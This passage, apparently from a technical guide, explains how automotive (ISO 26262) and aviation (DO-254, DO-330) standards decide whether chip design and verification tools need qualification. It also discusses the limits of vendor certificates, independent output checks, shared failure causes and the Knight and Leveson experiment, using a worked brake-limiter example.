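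Kits usually come with a safety manual, which sets out the conditions for using the tool. The manual matters most for tools the vendor has rated TCL1, because it has to list the reviews and checks the rating depends on. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* warns that users who skip these steps bypass the assumptions behind the rating. Bagnara considers a missing safety manual a bad sign.

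### What an assessor certifies

Vendors can hire outside assessors, such as TÜV SÜD, SGS-TÜV Saar and exida, to examine their evidence and issue certificates, but ISO 26262 does not require them to. Two certificates can both mention ISO 26262 and ASIL D even though the assessors examined quite different things.

Exida (2018) certified 40 chip design tools from Synopsys, a large vendor, stating that they had achieved TCL1 and were suitable for designs up to ASIL D. Synopsys had analysed how the tools could malfunction and defined measures to prevent or detect this, which it gives to users in its safety manuals. The rating depends on those measures, so the certificate supports the claim that users can catch the tools' errors, not that the tools rarely make any. Synopsys (2016) had earlier advertised TCL1 for its simulator as the "highest" confidence level, which makes it easy to mistake the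 rating for evidence that the simulator rarely makes errors.

In 2009, MathWorks qualified a code generator under a draft of the standard for customers who would check its output to different degrees. *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, by Conrad, Munier and Rauch, describes the company's complete workflow for checking the generated code. According to the certification report, users who follow all of it can be highly confident of catching errors, which puts the tool at TCL1. MathWorks assumed TCL2 for customers who wanted to use only part of the workflow. For them, it combined an evaluation of its development process by TÜV SÜD with validation of the tool. This is more useful to a buyer than a TCL1 rating alone, because the buyer has some evidence about the tool itself if the buyer's checks are weaker than the vendor assumed.

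### When a buyer can adopt the vendor's result

A vendor cannot know how every customer will use its tool, so it has to classify or qualify the tool for an assumed use. ISO 26262 lets a buyer adopt the resulting confidence level or qualification, but the buyer must first confirm that it is valid for the project. The buyer must also keep the actual use within the limits the vendor assumed.

For example, a vendor might put its synthesis tool at TCL1, assuming that customers will run equivalence checking on every final netlist and search it to confirm that the tool kept the duplicate logic it should have kept. The brake limiter team runs the equivalence checker but doesn't write the script that searches for the two copies of the comparison. Without that search, the tool is at TCL3 in this project even if its certificate lists TCL1, so the team has to write the script or qualify the tool.

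A team can more easily confirm that its process matches the safety manual if it compares the two line by line and names the person or script that carries out each required check. Stating only that the team "follows the vendor's flow" would not have revealed the missing script.

### Two public records

The public information about a certified tool varies a good deal, as two examples from 2025 and 2026 show.

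Questa is a family of simulation and verification tools from Siemens. In June 2025, Siemens' *Accelerated Safety Assurance with Questa One Functional Safety Solution* announced that TÜV Saar had independently analysed, audited and certified each tool in the newer Questa One range. Siemens offered customers the safety manual and certification reports for their own safety cases. The company's online register, *System certificates*, has separate entries for Questa and for its formal verification tools. These entries give the standard, the certificate holder, its locations and the assessor, but no tool version, intended use, qualification method or expiry date, although the register gives expiry dates for many of the company's other certificates.

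An older announcement is more specific about what the assessor certified. Mentor Graphics (2017), which Siemens bought that year, said that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified the compliance of its tool qualification report for Questa. A buyer needs to read that kind of report, because the register entry shows little more than that a certificate exists.

MathWorks' HDL Coder generates hardware descriptions from models, so engineers use it one step before synthesis. MathWorks' *Products Supported by IEC Certification Kit* lists support for the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 in every release from R2020a to R2026a, so a buyer can check the tool version and the edition of the standard straight away. The kit contains a TÜV SÜD certificate and a report on how the tool was qualified, according to MathWorks (2020).

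According to the notes to the MathWorks list, the products are not developed using a process certified to IEC 61508, so a buyer should not assume that the certificate is based on development under that standard. The notes also explain that TÜV's certification does not cover two of the standards in the table, including the one for vehicle cybersecurity, because those standards have no requirements for tool qualification. Someone who looked only at the table could easily conclude that HDL Coder had a cybersecurity certificate.

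### Does a certificate make the output trustworthy?

Advertising often implies that a certified tool leads to a safe product. Kulkarni, in *Achieving Automotive Functional Safety Compliance with ISO 26262 Certified Solido Custom IC*, tells carmakers that Siemens' certified Solido tools can give them confidence that their chips will meet safety regulations. Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, arguing that engineers can qualify a tool only in the context where they use it. Whether a tool's certification supports a claim about the product's safety depends on several premises that a buyer can check.

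The buyer has to use the tool in the way the assessor considered. This condition is easy to violate, as the missing script shows, and only the buyer can show that it is met. The certificate does not cover features that the assessor never examined.

The version in use also has to be the one the certificate covers. Siemens warns that some qualification reports claim to cover all future versions, which makes little sense because new versions bring new features and new bugs. Other vendors have their certificates extended as they release new versions. Elektroniknet's *Erweitertes TÜV-Zertifikat für Code-Coverage-Analyser* reports that TÜV SÜD extended the certificate for the code coverage tool Testwell CTC++ to version 10.3. A buyer who installs a small update halfway through a project should check whether the certificate covers it.

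An assessor can examine the tool bugs known at the time, but customers may find a serious one a month later. The vendor then has to tell its users, and each user has to work out whether the bug affects their chip. Siemens says that some vendors disclaim responsibility for confirming the evidence and for communicating it. A buyer should find out whether its vendor does this before the project starts, and should make somebody responsible for reading the errata.

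The remaining premise is that the assessor is competent and independent. Accreditation, which exida has, is some evidence of both. But the vendor chooses the assessor and presumably pays for the work, so an assessor with a reputation for being difficult might lose business. MathWorks says it chose TÜV SÜD for its reputation in tool certification. Rauch, who worked at TÜV SÜD, wrote the account of the project with two MathWorks employees. That relationship is closer than the word "independent" might suggest, although it does not show that the assessment was poor, and the paper states each author's employer. Bagnara holds some certification agencies partly responsible for misleading claims about certified tools. The best protection is to read the full report, as Bagnara advises, and to check whether the assessor ran or repeated any tests or only reviewed the vendor's documents.

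Even if all of these premises hold, the buyer has to look at the basis of the certificate. If it rests on validation, the buyer has direct evidence that the tool handles the tested features correctly. If it rests on an audit, the buyer has a reason to expect fewer bugs. If it rests on a TCL1 rating, the brake limiter team has good reason to think that its checks will catch a bad netlist, but the rating doesn't justify dropping those checks.

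## How DO-254 decides whether a tool needs qualification

A team building an aircraft chip also has to choose between checking a tool's output and qualifying the tool. Section 11.4 of DO-254 sets out the choice, mainly in a flow chart (Figure 11-1). Teams must assess every tool they use, but this only means working out what the tool does in their process and whether it needs qualification. Lange, Reeve and Wiltgen warn in *How Do You Qualify Tools for DO-254 Programs?* that people often confuse assessment with qualification and do more work than they need to.

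### The flow chart, item by item

The chart has ten items, and the tenth only marks the end:

| Item | Step or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the tool | Continue |
| 2 | Identify the process the tool supports | Continue |
| 3 | Does the team independently assess the tool's output? | If yes, stop |
| 4 | Is it a design tool at level A, B or C, or a verification tool at level A or B? | If no, stop |
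| 5 | Does the tool have relevant history? | If yes, stop |
| 6 | Establish a baseline and problem reporting | Continue |
| 7 | Basic qualification | Enough for verification tools, and for design tools at level C |
| 8 | What are the type of tool and the level? | Determines whether item 9 applies |
| 9 | Design tool qualification | Needed for design tools at levels A and B |

Items 1 and 2 are mostly record-keeping, but they limit the work that follows. Lange and colleagues point out that a team has to assess only the functions it uses, so a team with a purely digital chip can ignore a simulator's analogue features. But according to Cadence, a large vendor of chip design tools, the team may have to show that the unused features do not interfere. Its example is register retiming, in which a synthesis tool moves flip-flops to speed up a circuit. A team that does not want this might have to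 show that the option is off by default and stays off during synthesis.

Item 3, independent output assessment, decides most cases. The team must show by separate means that the tool's output is correct. For a synthesis tool, Cadence suggests running the same tests on the hardware description and the netlist and comparing the results. A team that assesses the output this way records its reasons and does not need to qualify the tool, even at level A. According to the FAA, it also does not have to formally assess the tool's problem reports if its output assessment is complete. The FAA sets out what that assessment must cover in a separate objective, CD-10.

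Item 4 exempts all tools at level D, and verification tools at level C. A simulator for a level C chip therefore needs no qualification, even if nothing else in the process would reveal its errors.

On the chart, relevant history is enough to end the assessment at item 5. The FAA now asks, in objective CD-11, for data showing that the history is relevant and credible, and it no longer accepts history alone for a design tool.

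A tool that still needs qualification after item 5 must have a baseline, a fixed version that the evidence will refer to, and a system for recording problems with it. The team then plans and carries out a basic qualification, using analysis or tests to confirm that the tool produces correct output for its intended use. Lange and colleagues say that teams usually write down the tool's functions as requirements and test each one. Cadence recommends including faulty inputs, to show that the tool handles them correctly or reports an error. Basic qualification is close to what ISO 26262 calls validation, and much of the earlier test plan for the equivalence checker would also work here.

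DO-254 gives little detail about design tool qualification. It refers applicants to the design assurance methods in its Appendix B, to the rules for software development tools in DO-178B (the aviation software document at the time), or to any other method the certification authority accepts. Lange and colleagues call the authorities "notoriously stringent" about this step. Cadence believes DO-254 was meant to spare applicants from qualification wherever possible, and advises anyone who reaches this point to look again for a way to check the tool's output.

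### Why design tools face stricter rules

An error in a design tool can go straight into the chip, whereas an error in a verification tool does harm only if the chip already contains a fault that the tool and every other check miss. Fischler and colleagues call this a fundamental difference. It is a good reason to apply stricter requirements to a level A synthesis tool than to a level A simulator, other things being equal.

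But the argument works best if few faults remain when the verification tool runs, or if other checks cover the same faults. Neither may be true for a lint tool, which reads a hardware description and reports breaches of coding rules, such as a rule that every flip-flop must have a defined starting value. At levels A and B, the FAA expects applicants to review the design against rules of this kind, and a lint tool can do this review for them. Airworthiness Certification Services' *DO-330 Tool Qualification Package* (2026), a set of templates and checklists, uses the example of a lint tool at level A or B, with no manual checking of the rules it covers.

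Suppose an unchecked synthesis tool (a design tool) puts a fault into one chip in 1,000. Suppose also that designers leave an average of one dangerous rule violation in each chip, and that a lint tool (a verification tool) misses 1% of them. If a colleague also reads the code and catches 90% of the violations the lint tool missed, about one chip in 1,000 still contains a violation, so the two tools do equal harm. Without that review, the figure rises to about one in 100, and the lint tool does ten times as much harm as the synthesis tool.

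These numbers are invented, and later tests would catch many of the faults from either tool. But designers probably do make far more errors than synthesis tools, as the accounts that Fischler and colleagues collected from developers suggest.

Under DO-254, the lint tool needs basic qualification at level A or B, because nothing else in a typical process checks its results. Lange and colleagues suggest treating each coding rule as a requirement and testing the tool on code that obeys the rule and code that breaks it. That seems adequate if the tool replaces only the manual check of those rules, because the tests cover that same use of the tool.

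A team might go further and cancel some of its simulations because the lint tool found no violations. The chart has no stricter category for this, even though the tool's errors are now more dangerous. At level C, the FAA still expects the applicant to show that the design follows its coding rules, but item 4 exempts the lint tool that supplies the evidence. The distinction between design and verification tools is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm a tool can do, because it leaves out how many faults reach the tool and which other checks the team has dropped.

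### What the FAA and EASA added

In their versions of AC 20-152A, the FAA and EASA clarify several items on the chart.

The FAA's objective CD-5 adds the review of synthesis and place-and-route reports described earlier, which DO-254 does not explicitly mention. The objective applies even at level C and even when the team has independently assessed the tool's output.

The review might catch a mistake that equivalence checking cannot, such as the merging of the brake limiter's two comparisons, because the report might list the logic the tool merged or removed. But the tool that made the mistake also produced the report, so a clean report is weak evidence that the netlist is right.

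The FAA also narrows an exemption for coverage tools. Item 4 excludes tools "used to assess the completion of verification testing, such as in an elemental analysis". Elemental analysis, a method for levels A and B, checks whether the tests have exercised each element of the design. The FAA considers the wording misleading because code coverage does not show that the tests cover the requirements completely. It therefore exempts only tools that measure whether requirements-based tests have exercised the code. A tool that generates test cases and uses coverage to determine when the requirements have been verified counts as a verification tool at item 4.

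For example, suppose the designer of the brake limiter mistakenly writes that the circuit should output 120 bar if the request is above 125 bar, instead of above 120, and otherwise pass the request on. Two tests, at 100 and 200 bar, execute every statement and both pass. A test generator that aims only for full statement coverage could stop there, although the circuit fails to limit requests from 121 to 125 bar. An engineer who wrote tests from the requirement would probably have tried 121 bar.

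The third change lets applicants qualify a design tool using DO-330, a newer aviation document on qualifying software tools. In 2020, Fischler and colleagues pointed out that none of the FAA's hardware guidance led to DO-330, and recommended that the FAA clarify its use. Both authorities now say that applicants may use it at item 9. The expectation is firmer for airborne software, where applicants should satisfy all of DO-330's applicable objectives under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017).

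### DO-330 and its five levels

The committee that revised DO-178B into DO-178C, the current document on airborne software, also wrote DO-330. The committee wanted other industries to be able to use DO-330, according to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013). Each industry therefore has to define its own criteria for choosing a tool qualification level (TQL), and DO-330 lists the objectives for each level.

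DO-178C has three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the level for each combination of criterion and DAL:

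| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A chip team has to adapt the wording, since its tools produce hardware. A synthesis tool clearly belongs under criterion 1.

Criterion 2 covers cases where a team cancels simulations because of a tool's results. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that a team using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them. At level A, a lint tool that replaces only the manual check of coding rules needs TQL-5. If the team also drops simulations because of the tool's results, it needs TQL-4. The FAA mentions DO-330 only for design tools, but the template from Airworthiness Certification Services also applies it to a lint tool on DO-254 projects.

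DO-178C also provides a standard for judging such a replacement. The purpose of qualification, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, is to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates. In the invented example, a lint tool that misses 1% of violations gives more confidence than a reviewer who misses 10%. But a team that already uses both would have less confidence in the results if it dropped the reviewer, because the tool alone is less reliable than the two together.

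The amount of work varies greatly between levels. At TQL-5, a user can qualify a commercial tool without any development data from the vendor. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool must do, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that it meets its requirements. If the vendor cannot supply this, Pothon says, the user may qualify the tool at TQL-5 instead and give up the extra credit, which here would mean running the simulations after all. According to Rapita Systems, testing at TQL-1 is almost as rigorous as testing for level A airborne software.

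Whatever the level, the evidence starts from the tool operational requirements, which describe what the user needs the tool to do. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, lists their contents under the older rules, including the tool's functions, its operating environment and its expected responses to abnormal conditions. For the brake limiter's synthesis tool, they might include the following:

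- The netlist must behave exactly like the hardware description for every VHDL construct that the project's coding rules allow.
- The tool must keep duplicate logic that the designer has marked.
- The tool must stop with an error if an input file is missing or incomplete.

Under DO-330, the vendor of a commercial tool can write a general version of these requirements, and the user can add whatever the project needs. The user's requirements can omit functions the project does not use, but the vendor's more detailed tool requirements must cover every function.

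Verification then shows that the tool meets its operational requirements. DO-330 adds a separate validation step because a tool can meet all its requirements and still be unsuitable for its intended use. The user reviews whether the requirements are complete enough for the credit the team wants to claim, and tests the tool in the environment where the project will run it. This review is the main chance to notice a missing requirement, such as the one about duplicate logic.

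The requirements also have to be testable. A requirement that the tool produce "an efficient netlist" can't be tested until someone specifies how many logic elements are acceptable. FAS (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, notes that DO-330's objective calls for requirements to be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, but the matching list of activities omits verifiability, so a user who works only from the activities could easily miss it.

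### The synthesis tool at level A

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer uses the brake limiter in a system whose failure could be catastrophic, so the chip has to meet level A. The team uses the same synthesis tool as before.

If the team runs equivalence checking on the final netlist and searches it for both copies of the comparison, the team can make a strong case for answering yes at item 3. With that answer, the synthesis tool needs no qualification, but the team still reviews the tool's report under CD-5.

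The team has to use the chart to assess the equivalence checker and the search script as well. Both are level A verification tools, so each needs basic qualification unless something else assesses its output. If the team uses DO-330 for the qualification, both tools will normally be at TQL-5. The checker would need TQL-4 if the team relied on its results to justify skipping simulations of the netlist.

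If nobody checks the netlist, the answer at item 3 is no, and the synthesis tool is a level A design tool. Fischler and colleagues followed this path through the chart and found it difficult from item 5 onwards. Synthesis tools have long histories, but mostly outside aviation, and few companies publish their records. The baseline also ties the team to one version of the tool. One major FPGA vendor released new software about every six months, so a team might be unable to install a fix for a known bug without reopening the qualification.

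At item 7, the team must show that the tool produces correct netlists. Fischler and colleagues say this would be easier with an independent way to verify the tool's output on test designs. But a team with such a method could probably apply it to the real netlist and stop at item 3.

Item 9 is harder still, because under DO-330 the tool would need TQL-1 and the vendor would have to supply most of the evidence, including the tool's requirements, design, code and test results. Kornecki found that vendors of software tools rarely disclose how their translation algorithms work, and thought that attempts to qualify a tool without those details would most likely fail. Vendors have since begun to sell qualification data, but Fischler and colleagues warn that the packages may not contain everything an applicant needs.

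Even a team that could obtain the data would have little reason to use it. Kornecki saw no incentive to qualify a development tool when checking its output takes much less effort and leads to the same outcome.

### How the result compares with ISO 26262

Both sets of rules waive qualification if the team checks the tool's output well enough. For the risk that the synthesis tool produces the wrong logic, the results are:

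| Check on the netlist | ISO 26262 | DO-254 at level A |
|---|---|---|
| None | TCL3: qualify the tool | Full design tool qualification |
| Simulation of selected cases | TCL2: qualify the tool | No qualification if the authority accepts the check as sufficient, otherwise full qualification |
| Equivalence checking | TCL1: no qualification | No qualification |

ISO 26262 and DO-254 differ more in how they treat verification tools. Embedded Computing Design's *Beyond TÜV* says ISO 26262 and DO-330 are similar in that both distinguish tools that can introduce an error from tools that can fail to detect one. But ISO 26262 gives both kinds the same impact rating, TI2, so an unchecked synthesis tool and an unchecked equivalence checker are both at TCL3. Under DO-330, the synthesis tool is at TQL-1, the strictest level, and the checker is at TQL-5, the least strict. An aviation team can therefore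 avoid the strictest level by qualifying the checker instead of the synthesis tool, while an automotive team that does the same still has to qualify a tool at TCL3.

The two standards also use the safety level differently. Under ISO 26262, the ASIL does not affect a tool's confidence level, so an unchecked simulator is at TCL3 even for an ASIL A chip. Under DO-254, the same simulator is exempt at DAL C, where a failure could still have major effects. The exemption saves work, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds if the simulator is the main check on the design.

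The two standards also treat coverage tools differently. Reactive Systems classified the coverage function of its own tool as TCL3 under ISO 26262, whereas DO-254 exempts a tool that only measures coverage, even at level A. The automotive result is easier to defend. The FAA is right that coverage is weak evidence that the tests are complete, but a false report could still hide the only sign that nobody had tested part of the chip.

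The two standards differ most in how they handle a partial check, such as simulating selected cases. Under ISO 26262, an automotive team can rate the check TD2 and accept TCL2. Under item 3 of DO-254's chart, the check either counts as an independent assessment, which removes the need for qualification, or it doesn't, and a team using a level A design tool must qualify the tool.

Lange and colleagues report that, in practice, the industry accepts the tests DO-254 requires, from the hardware description to the finished device, as sufficient assessment of synthesis and place-and-route tools. These tests go beyond simulating the netlist, but they cover only selected inputs. An aviation team could therefore avoid qualifying its synthesis tool at level A with evidence that a cautious automotive team would rate as TD2.

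Aviation has stronger outside control over whether a tool needs qualification. Cadence says representatives authorised by the FAA typically audit a project four times, starting with the plans. But these reviewers are under pressure to accept a team's independent assessment, because if they reject it, the team may have no realistic way to qualify a commercial synthesis tool. Fischler and colleagues found that reviewers generally accept the usual mix of manual review and chip testing, and suggest this may be partly because the reviewers know qualification is impractical.

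## When checking the output can replace trust in the tool

ISO 26262 and DO-254 both allow a team to use a tool that nobody has qualified, as long as the team checks the tool's output well enough. For the synthesis tool that produces the brake limiter's netlist, the argument has four premises:

1. The check covers every error the tool could make that matters.
2. The check does not share the tool's errors.
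3. The check works.
4. Someone acts on the result.

If all four are true, a faulty netlist will not end up in a chip, even if the synthesis tool is unreliable. If any is false, the team is still relying on the synthesis tool, perhaps without realising it.

Lange and colleagues report that aviation applicants often cited independent assessment of a tool's output as a reason to skip qualifying the tool, without giving sufficient evidence for it. The authorities responded by adding an objective on the subject.

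### What the check has to cover

That objective, CD-10 in the FAA's circular, is for the applicant to propose an independent assessment that verifies the tool's output and to justify that the assessment covers enough of it. The coverage needed depends on what the team uses the tool for. The brake limiter's synthesis tool has to preserve the logic and keep both copies of the comparison, so the assessment has to address both requirements.

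The FAA describes the purpose of the assessment as covering the tool's potential errors "completely", but the objective itself is "sufficient coverage". Complete coverage is realistic for a narrow question, such as whether two circuits have the same logic, but not for everything that could go wrong in a chip. A sensible way to meet the objective is to list the kinds of error the tool could make and name a check for each, much as an automotive team does under ISO 26262.

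The usual checks catch quite different faults. For the brake limiter, they compare as follows:

| Fault | Equivalence checking | Simulation of the netlist | Static timing analysis | Tests on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis drops the top bit's connection to the comparison | Yes | If a test uses a request from 128 to 248 bar | No | If a test uses a request from 128 to 248 bar |
| Synthesis merges the two copies of the comparison | No | If engineers simulate a break in one copy | No | No |
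| A path is too slow when the chip is hot | No | If the simulation includes delays for a hot chip and a test uses the path | Yes, if the timing constraints are right | If the chip is hot, and slow enough, during a test that uses the path |
| The designer set the threshold at 125 bar instead of 120 | No | If a test uses a request from 121 to 125 bar | No | If a test uses a request from 121 to 125 bar |

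Equivalence checking misses the wrong threshold because the hardware description and the netlist both contain it. This does not count against the check under CD-10, because the synthesis tool did not introduce the error. But the team still needs tests based on the requirement to catch it.

Fischler and colleagues found that designers tended to forget some of the constraints that static timing analysis needs, such as those for reset lines and secondary clocks. Simulation with realistic delays can expose some of these omissions, but it is slow. Designers also repeat place and route many times, so they usually simulate only key tests on the most critical paths.

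Teams usually test only a few copies of the chip. Those copies may work even if a signal arrives slightly later than the specification allows, while another copy fails. Testers also cannot reach every internal signal from the chip's pins. The FAA recommends physical tests, but accepts that a team may need to simulate the netlist after place and route to cover such signals, as well as timing and abnormal conditions. The team must then justify not using a physical test.

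No single check covers all four faults, and the merged copies would probably still need the separate search described earlier. Cadence recommends layering several tools so that they check one another. The layers help only if each kind of error is covered by at least one of them.

A team that relies only on its own checks can also miss what the vendor and other users already know about the tool, an objection that Fischler and colleagues raise against output assessment. The tool's problem reports are worth reading even where the FAA does not require a formal assessment of them, since a known bug may cause a kind of error that the team left off its list.

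### Errors that the tool and the check share

Suppose a tool makes an error once in 1,000 runs, and a check misses 5% of those errors. If the check's failures are unrelated to the tool's, an error gets through in 5 of every 100,000 runs.

Now suppose that a fifth of the tool's errors have a cause that also affects the check, so the check cannot detect them. In 100,000 runs, the tool makes 100 errors. The check misses all 20 that have the shared cause and 4 (5%) of the other 80, so 24 errors get through, nearly five times as many as before. Making the check more thorough barely helps, because even if it missed only 1% of the other 80, about 21 errors would still get through.

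Shared code is one such cause. A synthesis tool and an equivalence checker both read the hardware description, and a vendor might use the same code to do this in both. Suppose this code wrongly treats the eight-bit pressure as a signed number, so that values from 128 to 255 count as negative. A request for 200 bar becomes −56, which is less than 120, so the synthesis tool builds a circuit that lets the request through. The checker makes the same mistake and reports a match. A test of the netlist at 255 bar would reveal the error, because the tester took the expected output from the requirement and not from the hardware description.

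Two tools can also share a specification. Place-and-route tools and timing analysers both use the chip manufacturer's data on how long signals take to pass through each part of the device. If the data understate a delay, the place-and-route tool may produce a path that is too slow, and the analyser will approve it. An analyser from another company does not help, because it needs the same data. Fischler and colleagues recommend comparing at least a sample of simulated timings with measurements on the chip, which would expose this kind of error.

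They also note that FPGA manufacturers supply tools for every step from synthesis to simulation and testing, so one vendor may provide both the tool and the check. They say the simulator should at least be distinct from the place-and-route tool, and that running the simulation as the next step in an integrated tool would significantly weaken the claim of independence. Yet they would accept two distinct simulators from the same vendor as a check on each other, which seems generous unless the vendor can show that the two share little code.

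Cadence's advice to compare simulations of the hardware description and the netlist has a related weakness, because it treats a match as evidence that both the synthesis tool and the simulator work. If the simulator silently skips the test at 200 bar in both runs, the results still match, so the team doesn't notice the missing connection and counts the match as evidence that both faulty tools work. Cadence adds that laboratory tests on the finished part can strengthen the argument. In this example they are essential, because they are the only step that does not use the simulator.

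### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Two tools can fail in the same way even if they share no code, because the people who wrote them may have misunderstood the same thing. The best-known evidence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986).

They were testing N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed, which is much like checking one tool with another.

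Redundancy works well against physical wear, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software, whose faults come from its design.

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

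Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Similar teaching at one university does not explain it either, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

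One of these faults was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

In the published counts, a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, and a pair of programs failed together on about 13. Comparing a program's outputs with those of a second program chosen at random would therefore have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures, and possibly more, because two programs can fail on the same input and still give different answers. This is a useful check, but if the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on fewer than 0.5 inputs on average.

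Some pairs of programs failed on the same inputs much more often than average. One program from Irvine failed 936 times, and one from Virginia failed on 325 of those inputs. A team that used the Virginia program as its check could have missed more than a third of the Irvine program's failures, and could not have predicted this from where the two programs were written.

The experiment was limited to programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. However, Knight and Leveson note that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They say their result may not extend to other applications and does not show that N-version programming never works.

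Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, supported the more general concern in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom. For example, if two programs failed together on one input in a billion, a million tests would almost certainly show no joint failures, so the tests could not distinguish that rate from one in a trillion.

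According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. However, writing the implementations more cheaply does not make their failures any more independent.

### When correct outputs differ

Engineers can check a tool by running another tool on the same input and comparing the outputs, but Fischler and colleagues point out that this gives a clear answer only if there is a single correct output. Place-and-route tools typically start with a trial layout, make pseudo-random changes and mostly keep those that improve it. Two tools can therefore turn one netlist into very different layouts that are both correct, so a difference between the layouts doesn't show whether either is wrong. Even the same tool can produce a different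 layout on each run unless the engineers save and reuse the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of changes).

Netlists have a milder version of this problem. For chips at levels A and B, Fischler and colleagues recommend either qualifying the synthesis tool or showing that two different tools produce equivalent netlists. They considered converting both netlists to a standard form, with fixed names and order, and comparing the files. But synthesis tools also insert registers (groups of flip-flops) and rearrange operations, so two correct netlists may still differ.

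The better solution is to compare what the circuits do, as an equivalence checker does. Cadence had listed a checker in 2019 that compares any two descriptions, including two netlists, so Fischler and colleagues seem too pessimistic in writing in 2020 that no automated tool could compare independently produced netlists in this way. OneSpin's *Compliant and efficient development of airborne FPGAs and ASICs* advertises a checker for FPGAs that performs sequential equivalence checking, which compares behaviour over a series of clock ticks and so can allow for flip-flops that the synthesis tool has moved. Lange and colleagues describe using it after both synthesis and place and route, although the team still has to check timing separately.

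The number of possible inputs is a harder obstacle. A team can test all 256 requests to the brake limiter, but a circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion input combinations. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

Equivalence checking can cover every input without trying each one, but it can run out of time or memory on difficult circuits, such as large multipliers. A team that simulates those circuits instead should no longer claim that its check covers every input. Those circuits may also be the ones where a synthesis tool is most likely to make an error.

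Fischler and colleagues conclude that relying on independent assessment may not be "wholly satisfactory" for complex tools. They raise a similar problem with using two simulators. Running the second one doubles the work in one of the slowest steps of development, so a team under pressure may use it for only some of the tests. The records would then show two independent checks, although one covered much less than the other.

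### Acting on the result

A check is useful only if someone corrects the errors it finds. The helmet display team, which tolerated most of its 10,000 warnings, could easily have overlooked a serious one. False alarms increase this risk. Fischler and colleagues warn that many false reports from a simulator can hide real defects, and that developers may stop using a simulator that often produces them.

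Engineers can miss a problem at several points in place and route. The tool sometimes reports that it could not meet a timing constraint, and the designer has to decide what to do. Some tools can highlight the paths that are too slow, but only if someone finds and turns on that option.

In the earlier example without shared causes, the check caught 95 of the 100 errors in 100,000 runs. If engineers mishandle 10% of the errors it reports, another 9 or 10 will get through. That raises the number of errors that get through from 5 to 14 or 15, with more of them due to the engineers than to the check.

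A team can reduce this risk by making the build stop automatically unless the equivalence checker reports a complete match. An engineer who wants to override the result should have to give a reason, and a colleague should review it. This works well for a checker that gives a yes or no answer, but not for one that produces a long list of mostly harmless warnings. The team would first have to fix or rule out the harmless ones so that a new warning stands out.

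### Who checks the checker?

The equivalence checker could also be wrong. The team could check it with a simulator, but would then need a reason to rely on the simulator, and so on. ISO 26262 and DO-254 do not remove this problem, since both require the team to assess the checker itself as a tool.

One way to stop the regress is to use a checker so small that people can verify it themselves. For the brake limiter, a short script could calculate the netlist's output for each of the 256 requests and check that it equals the smaller of the request and 120. A colleague could read the whole script in a few minutes.

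This approach can also work for larger circuits, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. An equivalence checker can write out the steps of its proof, and a much smaller program can confirm that each step follows, so errors in the search for a proof do not matter. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the two circuits, which the equivalence checker built from their descriptions. If it treated the pressure as a signed number when building that model, every step of the proof could be valid and the netlist could still be wrong.

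Another option is to use several checkers that work differently. In the earlier calculation, a second check that also misses 5% of errors would reduce undetected errors from 5 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 400,000 if all failures were independent. If both checks missed the same fifth of the tool's errors, the second would only reduce undetected errors from 24 in 100,000 runs to about 20. How much the second check differs from the first therefore matters more than how thorough it is. Lange and colleagues recommend physical testing, as far as is reasonable, as the main way to confirm simulation results. This is a good choice because the physical chip does not depend on the simulator's code.

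Knight and Leveson similarly point out that hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. A chip team could likewise ask its vendors which components their tools share, and choose at least one check that does not use those components.

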